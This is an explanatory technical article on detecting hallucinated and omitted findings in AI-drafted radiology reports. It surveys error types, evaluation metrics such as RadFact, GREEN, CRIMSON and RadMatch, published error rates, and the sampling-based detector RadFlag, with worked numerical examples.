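# Detecting hallucinated findings in AI-generated radiology and medical image reports

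## AI-drafted imaging reports and how they go wrong

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an X-ray or scan for the doctor who ordered it. Over the past few years, research groups and companies have built AI models that draft the report from the image for a radiologist to correct and sign. The drafts read like reports written by radiologists, but some contain false statements, and some leave out findings that are clearly visible in the image. In this field, hallucination detection means finding these errors automatically so that the radiologist knows where to look.

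### From image to text

Reports usually have three parts. The indication gives the reason for the examination, such as "cough and fever, possible pneumonia". The findings section describes the image. The impression is a short conclusion with the likely diagnosis and any follow-up the radiologist recommends.

Much of the research on report generators, the AI models that write drafts, concerns the findings section. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes this section as an inventory of normal observations, disease, fractures and supporting devices, with locations, severity and changes since earlier examinations. Each entry, called a finding, is one clinical observation. "Small left pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) is a finding, and so is "no pneumothorax" (no air in that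 space).

A report generator is typically a vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A further layer converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. From there the model works as other language models do: it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. For an image *x*, a context *c* (the prompt, the indication, perhaps an earlier report) and a draft of *T* tokens *y*₁ … *y*_T, the probability of the whole draft is

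p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = ∏ₜ p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*, *c*)

The model predicts each word from the image and the preceding words, but nothing in the formula ensures that the image has much influence. Radiologists write in stock phrases. After "no pleural effusion or", the next word is very probably "pneumothorax" whatever the image shows, because thousands of training reports end the sentence that way. No later step compares the finished sentence with the image. The training reports also contain statements based on information outside the image, such as last week's scan or the patient's history, and a model can learn to write similar statements without having that information.

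### Kinds of error

Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, define a hallucination as coherent output that the image or the patient's clinical context does not support. Some researchers also count missed findings as hallucinations. Because the two need different detection methods, it helps to distinguish hallucinated findings, which the draft states without support from the image, from omissions, which are visible in the image and should be in the draft but are not.

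The most obvious error is an invented finding, such as a pneumothorax reported on a normal X-ray. Wang and Li (2026) note in *HalluCXR* that this could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, and that omitting a real pleural effusion could delay its drainage. A draft can also get the side wrong. If it reports a left pleural effusion as a right one, it both hallucinates a finding and omits a real one. It can get the severity wrong, for example by calling a mild edema (fluid in the lung tissue) severe. It can also invent a comparison, for example by stating that an effusion "has decreased" when the model received no earlier scan.

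Location errors are often subtler than confusing left and right. Sharma and colleagues print one AI draft that places the tip of a new central venous catheter in the upper superior vena cava, the large vein that enters the heart. One reviewing radiologist changed the location to the right brachiocephalic vein, a second wrote that the tip looped into the lower right jugular vein, and a third left the sentence unchanged. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten draft-writing models, says in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) that the models are generally poor at measuring findings and locating them exactly.

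These errors take other forms in other kinds of imaging. PET maps the activity of a radioactive tracer in the body, and Alshahrani and Behzad describe invented tracer uptake that a doctor could mistake for the spread of cancer.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each sentence (or each finding, or the whole report) an uncertainty score, which is meant to be higher where an error is more likely. When the score crosses a threshold, the software flags that text for review. The table shows an invented draft of ten sentences with a threshold of 0.5.

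| | Draft sentence | Truth | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pneumothorax. | Correct | 0.10 | |
| 2 | Breathing tube tip in the mid trachea. | Correct | 0.15 | |
| 3 | Heart size is normal. | Correct | 0.20 | |
| 4 | Small right pleural effusion. | Wrong: it is on the left | 0.30 | |
| 5 | Sternotomy wires are intact. | Correct | 0.35 | |
| 6 | Mild atelectasis at both lung bases. | Correct | 0.55 | Yes |
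| 7 | Severe pulmonary edema. | Wrong: it is mild | 0.60 | Yes |
| 8 | Old right rib fractures. | Correct | 0.65 | Yes |
| 9 | Consolidation in the left upper lobe. | Wrong: there is none | 0.80 | Yes |
| 10 | The edema has worsened since yesterday. | Wrong: no earlier scan exists | 0.90 | Yes |

Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong. Here the detector flags five sentences and three of them are wrong, so precision is 60%. Flag recall is the share of wrong items that are flagged. The detector flags three of the four wrong sentences, so recall is 75%. Both depend on the flagging threshold.

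AUROC does not. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four wrong and six correct sentences make 24 pairs. The wrong sentence scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being correct. If one minus the score is the detector's confidence that a sentence is correct, the five unflagged sentences have an average confidence of 78%, and 80% of them are correct. The five flagged sentences have an average confidence of 30%, and 40% are correct. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, and their average, 6 points or 0.06, is called the expected calibration error. A detector can rank sentences well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score in the table were halved, the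 AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the stated confidence would be far too high and no sentence would reach the threshold.

The table has no row for omissions because only sentences in the draft are scored. If the same image also showed a broken collarbone that the draft didn't mention, every figure above would be unchanged.

### The data behind most of the numbers

Researchers train and test most detectors on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. They judge whether a draft is right or wrong by comparing it with the radiologist's report, called the reference report. Many studies reduce the reference report to CheXpert labels, using a program that marks each of 14 observations, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or fracture, as present, absent or uncertain.

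This saves anyone from having to look at the images again, but radiologists' reports contain errors too, and those errors carry over into the reference. The images also all come from a single institution, and a model's results can change a good deal from one hospital to another. Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-2, a strong chest X-ray model that Microsoft had trained on several public datasets, on X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. On most of the main measures, it scored at least 10 percentage points below their own model, which had the advantage of training on Mayo data.

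### How common the errors are

Estimates vary widely. HalluCXR (Wang and Li, May 2026) is at the high end. It tested six models on 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, using three prompts per image, which produced 15,408 records. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, three open models (InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL) and BiomedCLIP, which only matches images to a list of labels and writes no free text. All are now dated, and none is a specialist report generator. Only one prompt asked for a description of all findings. Another asked a yes-or-no question about one finding, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations.

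Wang and Li counted errors in two ways. The first was a keyword search that recognises negation ("no evidence of") and compares the findings in the output with 12 CheXpert labels for disease. By this count, which includes omissions, between 61.9% and 82.3% of each model's outputs contained an error. For the open-ended descriptions alone, the task closest to drafting a report, the range was 79.1% to 97.2%. The second count used a language model, Gemini, as a judge. It received the labels, the radiologist's report and the output, and graded each error from 1 to 3, where 3 meant a wrong treatment or a missed finding. Between 36.4% and 80.2% of outputs contained at least one error of grade 3. (GPT-5.1's figure, 46.8%, comes from the keyword search, because GPT-5.1 served as the second judge.)

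The keyword count agreed well with 250 human annotations. The judge's figures are more doubtful. In a check on 210 outputs, the human annotators found 38 free of error, and the judge passed only 4 of those 38. Its grades were within one point of the human grades 97.1% of the time, but on a three-point scale only the mildest and most severe grades are more than one point apart. The annotators were two of the study's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics, and Gemini was grading a Gemini model among others. The severe-error rates are probably too high, by an amount that can't be determined from the study.

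About half of the 44,888 errors were invented findings, and another 30% were omissions. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and pleural effusion, and most often missed rare ones. They missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures, though each of these appeared in only about 20 images. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on how often findings appear in their training text. Normal X-rays had the largest share of grade 3 errors, 51.9% compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for abnormal ones. The prompt may partly explain this, because asking for a differential diagnosis of a healthy chest encourages speculation.

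Wang and Li also tested output length as a detector, which takes very little compute, and obtained an AUROC of 0.782. Most of that comes from the mix of prompts, because answers to yes-or-no questions are short and more often right. Among open-ended descriptions alone, the AUROC falls to 0.645. They then pooled the six models' outputs and kept only findings that at least three models had mentioned. This reduced the rate of invented findings from 0.329 to 0.054 but raised the omission rate from 0.124 to 0.530.

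A November 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues had very different results. Their chest X-ray model, MAIRA-X, was trained by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic on 3.1 million examinations, with a focus on lines and tubes, the catheters and other devices that doctors place in a patient's body. Nine radiologists reviewed original and AI-written reports for 600 examinations without knowing which was which, and three radiologists reviewed each report. Half of the examinations matched the mix expected in practice, and the other half were harder and had more lines and tubes.

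| Share of reports with | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence in need of correction | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

A "critical" error here is a clinically significant one, meaning that it matters for the patient's care. Sharma and colleagues call the two critical-error rates comparable, although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). The drafts do worse mainly because of omissions, where the gap is 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for faulty sentences. The study has no separate rate for hallucinated findings, because faulty sentences also include those with a wrong location or a missing detail.

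The reviewers also disagreed on what was wrong. In 82% of cases, only one of the three radiologists had marked the sentence or omission. Sharma and colleagues therefore asked the three most senior reviewers to go over every report that anyone had marked as critical and decide by majority. The rates fell to 1.2% for original reports and 3.1% for drafts, but the drafts' rate was now about two and a half times that of the originals, up from one and a half times.

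The gap between 4.6% and 80.2% reflects differences in models and tasks as much as differences in judges. The share of bad reports strongly affects a detector's precision, so a detector that works well on a weak model's drafts may raise mostly false alarms on a strong model's. For example, suppose a detector flags 80% of bad reports and mistakenly flags 10% of good ones. If 60% of 1,000 reports are bad, it flags 480 bad reports and 40 good ones, a precision of 92%. If 4.6% are bad, it flags about 37 bad reports and 95 good ones, and precision drops to 28%.

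### Where draft reporting stands

In the United States, companies cannot sell software that drafts reports from images until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. For now, radiology practices use it in approved research studies, as Palmer reports. Three products have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives their makers closer contact with the agency and priority in its review. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced the first, for Cognita's chest X-ray model, in March 2026. Aidoc (2026) followed in June with First Read. Its designation covers four life-threatening findings, but the company expects the product to draft text on more than 100, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The third designation, for Harrison.ai's product, came in November. A designation is not a clearance, and all three products remain investigational.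 Only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever reached authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

By early December 2026, no FDA clearance of a report-drafting product had made the news. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an older kind of tool, which detects and locates abnormalities. In September, the FDA gave Cognita a $1.29 million contract to develop a method in which several language models evaluate AI-written reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

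## Measuring agreement between a draft and a reference report

A detector needs thousands of draft statements labelled right or wrong. That is too many for radiologists to label by hand, so nearly every research group uses software to compare the drafts with reference reports. The software labels a draft statement an error if it disagrees with the reference. The method of comparison therefore determines what counts as a hallucination. Because the detector's precision, recall and AUROC all depend on these labels, two methods can give the same detector very different results.

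Most of these methods began as metrics, which are scores for ranking report generators against one another. The oldest, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that two texts share. This works poorly in radiology. "Small left pleural effusion" and "small right pleural effusion" share three of their four words, but a doctor who trusted the wrong one could put a drain in the wrong side of the chest. Anderson reported that Scott Adams, a radiologist in Saskatchewan, said at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting that traditional metrics often reward similar wording, or correctness on a limited set of findings.

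Newer metrics compare clinical content, and one pair of reports can show how these metrics differ. Suppose the reference report is "small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" and the draft is "small right pleural effusion, rib fracture, no pneumothorax". The draft puts the effusion on the wrong side and, we assume for now, invents the fracture.

### Condition labels and graphs

CheXbert is a small language model that assigns the 14 CheXpert labels described earlier and leaves a label blank if the report does not mention the observation. In a common version of the score, only "present" counts as positive. Precision is then the share of the draft's positive labels that the reference also has, recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that the draft also has, and F1 combines them:

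F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the reference has one positive label, pleural effusion. The draft has two, pleural effusion and fracture. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. CheXbert detects the fracture but has no label for the side of an effusion, so it counts the effusion as correct. Researchers normally calculate F1 for each condition over a whole test set, but that also misses errors about the side. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also points out that CheXbert's 14 labels cover only common chest X-ray findings.

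RadGraph, an extraction model trained on human-annotated reports, keeps more of each sentence by turning the report into a graph. The nodes are entities, either body parts or observations, and each observation is marked present, absent or uncertain. The links are relations, such as "located at" or "modifies". RadGraph F1 measures how much the draft's graph and the reference report's graph overlap in entities and relations.

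A plausible graph of the reference has five entities: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" (present) and "pneumothorax" (absent). It has three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". The draft's graph has seven entities and four relations. Four entities and two relations match, which gives an entity F1 of 0.67 and a relation F1 of 0.57.

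Both mistakes lower the score, because "left" is missing and "right", "rib" and "fracture" are extra. But RadGraph F1 doesn't weight words by importance. If the draft had kept the correct side and written "tiny" instead of "small", it would have lost just as much as it did for the wrong side. The score also depends on the extraction model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, list parsing errors and unfamiliar kinds of report among its limits.

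### Entailment in both directions

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, introduced RadFact, which uses entailment, the relation in which one text supports a statement made in another. RadFact compares the reports as lists of sentences, each with at most one observation. A general language model, Llama 3 70B in the original version, then decides for each sentence whether the other report entails it. This produces two numbers:

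- RadFact precision is the share of draft sentences that the reference entails. Hallucinated findings lower it.
- RadFact recall is the share of reference sentences that the draft entails. Omissions lower it.

In the example, the reference entails only one of the draft's three sentences, "no pneumothorax", so precision is 1/3. The draft entails one of the reference's two sentences, so recall is 1/2. Naming the wrong side counts as two errors, an unsupported right effusion and a missing left one.

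RadFact is convenient for labelling hallucinations because it judges each draft sentence separately. But it gives only a yes or no verdict, so an effusion reported on the wrong side gets the same verdict as a fracture with no basis at all. When Bannur and colleagues applied RadFact to their own generator, MAIRA-2, the reference reports supported only 52.9% of its sentences on MIMIC-CXR.

### Counting and weighing errors

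GREEN asks a language model to list the differences between the reports. It has six categories:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison

The model also decides whether each error is clinically significant, meaning that it could change a clinical decision, and it counts the findings that match. The score is

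GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

and it is 0 if nothing matches. To build the model, Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the annotations. Hospitals can run it on their own computers. The prompt contains one odd instruction, to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, which conflicts with the categories for false and missing findings.

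In the example, "no pneumothorax" matches, the wrong side is a location error, and the fracture is a false finding. If both errors are significant, GREEN is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Matching normal statements also raise the score, which can hide errors. If both reports also stated that the heart was normal in size and the lungs were clear, the score would rise to 3/5, or 0.60, even though the draft would contain the same two errors.

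*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by leaving out normal findings. It weights each abnormal finding: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but affects treatment, 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. The weight depends on the patient's age and the reason for the examination. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old, because it is expected at that age, but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

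A matched finding of weight *w* earns a credit of *w* × *w*/(*w* + *E*), where *E* adds 0.5 for each significant mistake in its details. If *C* is the total credit, *F* the total weight of false findings and *W* the total weight of the findings in the reference, the score is

(*C* − *F*)/*W*

when that is zero or more. When it is negative, the formula becomes −*A*/(1 + *A*), with *A* = *F* − *C*, which keeps the score above −1. (If the reference has no findings with any weight, a draft without weighted false findings scores 1.) When the reference does contain significant abnormalities, a score of 0 is what a report of a completely normal chest would get. A negative score suggests that a radiologist would do better to start from a normal template than to correct the draft.

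The published guideline doesn't specify a weight for a small effusion or a rib fracture, so suppose each weighs 0.5. The effusion on the wrong side gets a credit of 0.25, the fracture gets a penalty of 0.5, and the score is −0.20. If the fracture were harmless and expected in that patient, its weight would be 0 and the score would be 0.50.

### RadMatch

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, split the comparison into separate steps and kept a record of each one.

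1. **Extract.** A language model breaks each report into single findings, normal ones included. It records whether each is normal or abnormal, its side, any measurements and any change since an earlier scan. It also assigns one of four levels of importance: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. **Match.** The language model pairs findings that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair, so the contradiction counts as one error and not as an omission plus an invention.
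3. **Grade.** Fixed rules and the language model compare each pair on ten attributes, including side, location, severity and size. They grade each difference as major if it would change the patient's management, and otherwise as minor.
4. **Count.** A major difference is an error. So is an abnormal finding that appears only in the draft, and so is a finding that appears only in the reference, unless it is a routine normal statement.

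The main result is the number of significant errors. If *E* is the set of errors in draft *c* relative to reference *r*, and σ(*e*) is the importance of error *e*, then

sER(*r*, *c*) = Σ 1[σ(*e*) ∈ {critical, urgent, notable}], summed over all *e* in *E*

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts every error that is not routine. An error in a matched finding is assigned the highest importance on either side of the match, so understating the importance of an urgent finding counts as an urgent error.

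In the example, RadMatch pairs the two effusions and grades the change of side as major. Its rules class a small effusion as notable. They do not list rib fractures, but a new one that needs treatment or follow-up would meet the general definition of notable. That makes two significant errors. If the draft had left out "no pneumothorax", RadMatch would count no error if the patient came in for a routine examination, but a critical error if the patient came in after a fall.

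| Metric | Effusion on the wrong side | Invented rib fracture | "No pneumothorax" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | Not detected | False positive label | No effect on F1 | F1 0.67 |
| RadGraph | One entity missing, one extra | Two extra entities | Match | Entity F1 0.67, relation F1 0.57 |
| RadFact | Unsupported, and also missing | Unsupported | Supported | Precision 0.33, recall 0.50 |
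| GREEN | Location error | False finding | Match | 0.33 |
| CRIMSON | Half credit | False finding | Ignored | −0.20 (assumed weights) |
| RadMatch | Significant error | Significant error | Correct | 2 errors |

These differences also affect how detectors score. Suppose a detector flags only the effusion sentence. With CheXbert labels, the flag is a false alarm and the detector has missed the only error, so precision and recall are both zero. With RadFact labels, the same flag catches one of two errors, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%.

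### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers validate a metric by asking radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports and checking whether the metric ranks those reports in a similar order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows results from Corbière and colleagues and from a separate comparison in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026).

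| Metric | ReXVal (Corbière) | RadEval (Corbière) | RadEval (Bologna) | RaTE-Eval (Bologna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | – | – |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | – | – |

The ReXVal column deserves the least weight, even though its scores look the most impressive. Six radiologists agreed with one another at 0.81 on that test set, so RadMatch comes close to the level of agreement between radiologists. But the "drafts" in ReXVal are reports on other patients, retrieved from the MIMIC-CXR training data, and many of their errors are probably obvious. Corbière and colleagues found that counting the words in each draft gives a tau of 0.59, higher than RadGraph F1.

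RadEval contains drafts written by report generators, and agreement there is much lower. RadMatch has a large lead, partly because it separates difficult examinations from easy ones. Among drafts of the same examination, its lead over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10.

The two groups disagree on whether GREEN or CRIMSON is better. The order depends on the test, and neither metric is a close substitute for a radiologist. Baharoon and colleagues, who developed CRIMSON, tested both on 30 cases designed to probe clinical judgement. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 and GREEN in 10, but those cases illustrate the principles on which they built CRIMSON. Bologna and colleagues found that GREEN did better on both of their test sets, one of which covers nine kinds of imaging. They ran the metrics with different language models from the one CRIMSON's developers had used, and their version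 of RadEval has only findings sections. GREEN also scored higher in Corbière and colleagues' data, at 0.28 to 0.23, when they looked at findings sections separately and kept only examinations where a metric gave the drafts different scores.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee good labels. Bologna and colleagues found that most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors in drafts where radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few in drafts with more than six. Some labels may therefore be false when a generator is strong and its drafts have few errors. When the researchers planted errors in real reports, the models found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions if a report had more than one.

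The extra steps in RadMatch do not improve its ranking either. Corbière and colleagues gave the same language model both reports and asked it for the number of significant errors. This single-step method scored 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEval, about as well as the full procedure. The extra steps do record which finding is wrong and why, and a detector that flags individual findings needs labels at that level.

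### The radiologists' audit of RadMatch

Three radiologists checked that record on 60 examinations: 24 chest CTs, 24 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis, and 12 chest X-rays. Each radiologist reviewed 20 examinations, and together they reviewed 1,091 findings and pairs of findings. They confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions, which include decisions that a finding had no counterpart in the other report. They also confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted and 99.4% of its decisions that there was no error.

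The radiologists and RadMatch disagreed more about the importance of errors. Of 100 errors that RadMatch called significant, the radiologists kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They upgraded only 10 insignificant errors to significant. Anyone who uses RadMatch to label serious hallucinations should expect about a quarter of the labels to be too severe.

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, and people tend to accept a reasonable answer they have already seen. The reviewing software displayed the two reports but not the images, so the audit shows that RadMatch compares texts accurately, but not whether an "unsupported" finding was missing from the scan.

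### Report generators against a normal template

Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to test 13 report generators for CT and 10 for chest X-rays on seven public datasets. As a baseline, they built a template of a normal examination for each dataset from normal reports in its training data, and submitted the same text for every patient. The template misses almost every abnormality but contains almost no invented findings. Radiologists often start from such a template, so a generator that makes more errors than the template is of doubtful use to them.

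The table gives significant errors per report for the template and two of the generators on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Source of report | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported or misstated findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| | MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
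| | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| | CT-CHAT | 1.77 | 0.47 | 2.24 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| | Merlin | 4.98 | 1.52 | 6.50 |

On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten generators beat the template: CheXagent-2 3B, CheXOne and MAIRA-2. Across all three chest X-ray datasets, generators beat it in 6 of 30 tests. On CT, generators beat the template in only 2 of 41 tests, both on CT-RATE, and did significantly worse in 38. They described at most 38% of the significant findings in the references without a major error, and they added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report.

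Some of these claims plainly did not come from the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 57% of patients whose reference mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. NV-Reason-CT's figures were 47% and 11%, which suggests it was responding to something in the scan. Merlin reported a removed uterus in 84% of the Merlin-CT examinations, and in 86% of patients whose reference described a prostate.

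### Findings the radiologist left out

A draft that reports a hysterectomy in a patient with a prostate is clearly wrong, whatever the radiologist left out of the reference. Most unsupported findings are harder to judge because they may be real findings that the radiologist omitted. Every metric in this section nevertheless treats an abnormality as absent if the reference does not mention it. CheXbert's F1 does not distinguish "not mentioned" from "absent". RadFact requires support from the reference, and CRIMSON's developers define an abnormal finding that appears only in the draft as a hallucination. Corbière and colleagues adopt the same rule for RadMatch but acknowledge that some unsupported claims may be true.

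Suppose the X-ray in the example does show an old rib fracture, but the radiologist left it out because the referring doctor had asked about pneumonia. The metrics still label the fracture as invented, even though the draft is right. A detector that checks the image and correctly gives the sentence a low uncertainty score is then marked as missing a hallucination. A detector that has only learned that radiologists rarely mention old fractures flags the sentence and is marked correct. Such labels can favour detectors that predict what radiologists write over detectors that recognise what is in the image.

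In a case described by Corbière and colleagues, NV-Reason-CT reported a catheter running from the esophagus into the stomach of a patient on a breathing tube. The finding was probably correct, since patients with breathing tubes often have feeding tubes as well, but RadMatch counted it as a significant error because the reference report did not mention a catheter.

Nobody has measured how often this happens across the common datasets. The 8.0% omission rate for original reports in the Mayo Clinic study is only a partial guide, because it leaves out true but trivial findings that the reviewers didn't count as missing. The problem should be worse where radiologists write less. MAIRA-2's RadFact precision was above 70% on one set of American X-rays but 56% on PadChest-GR, and Bannur and colleagues suggest this may be because PadChest-GR's reports are shorter.

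On Merlin-CT, the best generator would match the template if just 3% of its unsupported claims did not count as errors. On the CT datasets CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM, the best generators would need 43% and 69%. About half as many would be enough if the claims were true findings that the radiologist had omitted, because the template would have missed those findings too. The generators would therefore still trail the template on CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM if the references omitted a moderate number of findings, but the template's narrow lead on Merlin-CT might disappear.

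Some metrics do not penalise certain harmless differences between a draft and its reference. CRIMSON gives no weight to expected or harmless findings, because radiologists differ in whether they report them. RadMatch does not penalise a draft for an extra normal statement such as "no rib fracture". A strict entailment test would penalise that statement, because a reference that does not mention the ribs cannot support a claim that they are intact.

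Yang and colleagues remove comparisons with earlier scans before scoring and also ignore the impression section, which often draws on the patient's history. RadMatch keeps the comparisons, so a generator without access to earlier scans can lose points for failing to call an effusion "new". This accounted for at most 0.11 errors per report in the CT tests, a small effect compared with that of unsupported claims.

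None of these metrics can flag errors in a new patient's draft, because the radiologist has not yet written a report to compare it with. Another text has to serve as the reference, such as a second draft of the same image from the same generator, which RadGraph or GREEN can compare with the first.

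## Comparing several drafts of the same image

A report generator can write different drafts of a report on the same image because it picks each word partly at random. If nine of ten drafts mention a left pleural effusion and only one mentions a rib fracture, the fracture is the more doubtful finding. Sampling methods generate extra drafts and give a statement a high uncertainty score if few of those drafts support it. These methods don't need a reference report or access to the model's internals, so they also work with commercial generators that return only text.

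A setting called temperature controls how much the drafts differ. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then at temperature *T* it picks token *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word is either "left", with a probability of 0.9, or "right", with a probability of 0.1. The probability of "left" rises to 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and is practically 1 at 0.1, but falls to 0.75 at 2. If the temperature is too low, the drafts are nearly identical and comparing them reveals nothing, while too high a temperature makes even findings that are plain in the image drop out of some drafts.

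### RadFlag

Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, applied this idea to chest X-ray reports. Their method has four steps.

1. The generator writes the draft to be checked at temperature 0.1, then ten more drafts at a higher temperature.
2. GPT-4 compares each sentence of the first draft with the ten others and decides whether each one supports it fully, partly or not at all.
3. The software counts the drafts that support the sentence fully or partly. It flags the sentence if the count is below a threshold, which the researchers calibrated on 300 reports to limit false alarms. The threshold was 6 for one generator, MedVersa, and 4 for another, RaDialog.
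4. The software flags the whole report if it contains at least a set number of flagged sentences, such as two.

The researchers chose the higher temperature by reading sample drafts, and settled on 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog.

Two rules about support affect the results. Any draft that doesn't mention a pneumothorax counts as support for a normal statement such as "no pneumothorax", because radiologists often leave out normal findings. A draft counts as partial support if it describes the same finding with a different severity, size or location. Zhang and colleagues count partial support because high-temperature drafts often get details wrong. In one case, the first draft correctly placed a breathing tube 2.5 inches from the carina (the point where the windpipe divides), but a high-temperature draft placed it 3.5 inches away.

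They tested the method on 208 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4 labeled the sentences by comparing them with the reference reports. This time, a partial match counted as an error. The table gives their results, with some rates calculated from their counts.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,428 | 1,355 |
| Share of all sentences that are wrong | 37% | 48% |
| Flag precision | 73% | 71% |
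| Flag recall | 28% | 24% |
| Share of correct sentences flagged | 6% | 9% |
| Share of unflagged sentences that are wrong | 31% | 43% |

A flagged MedVersa sentence is about twice as likely to be wrong as the average sentence. The absence of a flag is much less informative, since 31% of unflagged sentences are also wrong.

Recall is lower because partial matches count as errors when a draft is compared with the reference report, but as support when it is compared with other drafts. Suppose the draft describes the heart as "mildly" enlarged, while the reference report and all ten other drafts describe it as "moderately" enlarged. GPT-4 labels the sentence as an error, but RadFlag cannot flag it because all ten drafts support it.

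The labels are also imperfect. When three clinicians judged 547 sentences against the reference reports, GPT-4 agreed with them on 84%. The clinicians found support for 42 of the 221 sentences that GPT-4 had called unsupported. GPT-4 also counted the support in the extra drafts, so one misreading could cause a correct sentence to be both flagged and labeled as an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated mistakes may inflate their figures.

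They found that the flags worked well for devices and bones but separated right from wrong less clearly for the lungs, the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and the heart. Their counts for MedVersa give a more mixed picture:

| Subject of the sentence | Share wrong | Flag precision | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 77% | 86% | 38% |
| Bones | 18% | 100% | 64% |
| Heart and mediastinum | 37% | 71% | 25% |
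| Lungs | 38% | 62% | 20% |
| Pleura | 18% | 56% | 13% |

The precision for devices is high partly because most device sentences are wrong. A detector that flagged all of them would reach 77%. The result for bones rests on only 11 errors. For the pleura, a flag triples the chance that a sentence is wrong, but RadFlag misses seven out of eight errors, probably in part because of its rule for normal statements. It flags a false "no pneumothorax" from MedVersa only if at least five of the ten other drafts report a pneumothorax.

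The 57 MedVersa drafts with two or more flagged sentences contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, compared with 1.9 in the 151 accepted drafts. For RaDialog the difference was smaller, 3.6 compared with 2.7. Some of the gap may reflect length, because a long draft has more sentences to get wrong and more to flag. Raising the MedVersa threshold to four flagged sentences picked out 11 very poor drafts, which averaged 7.8 hallucinations, but the accepted drafts still averaged 2.2. A radiologist would therefore have to check the accepted drafts as well.

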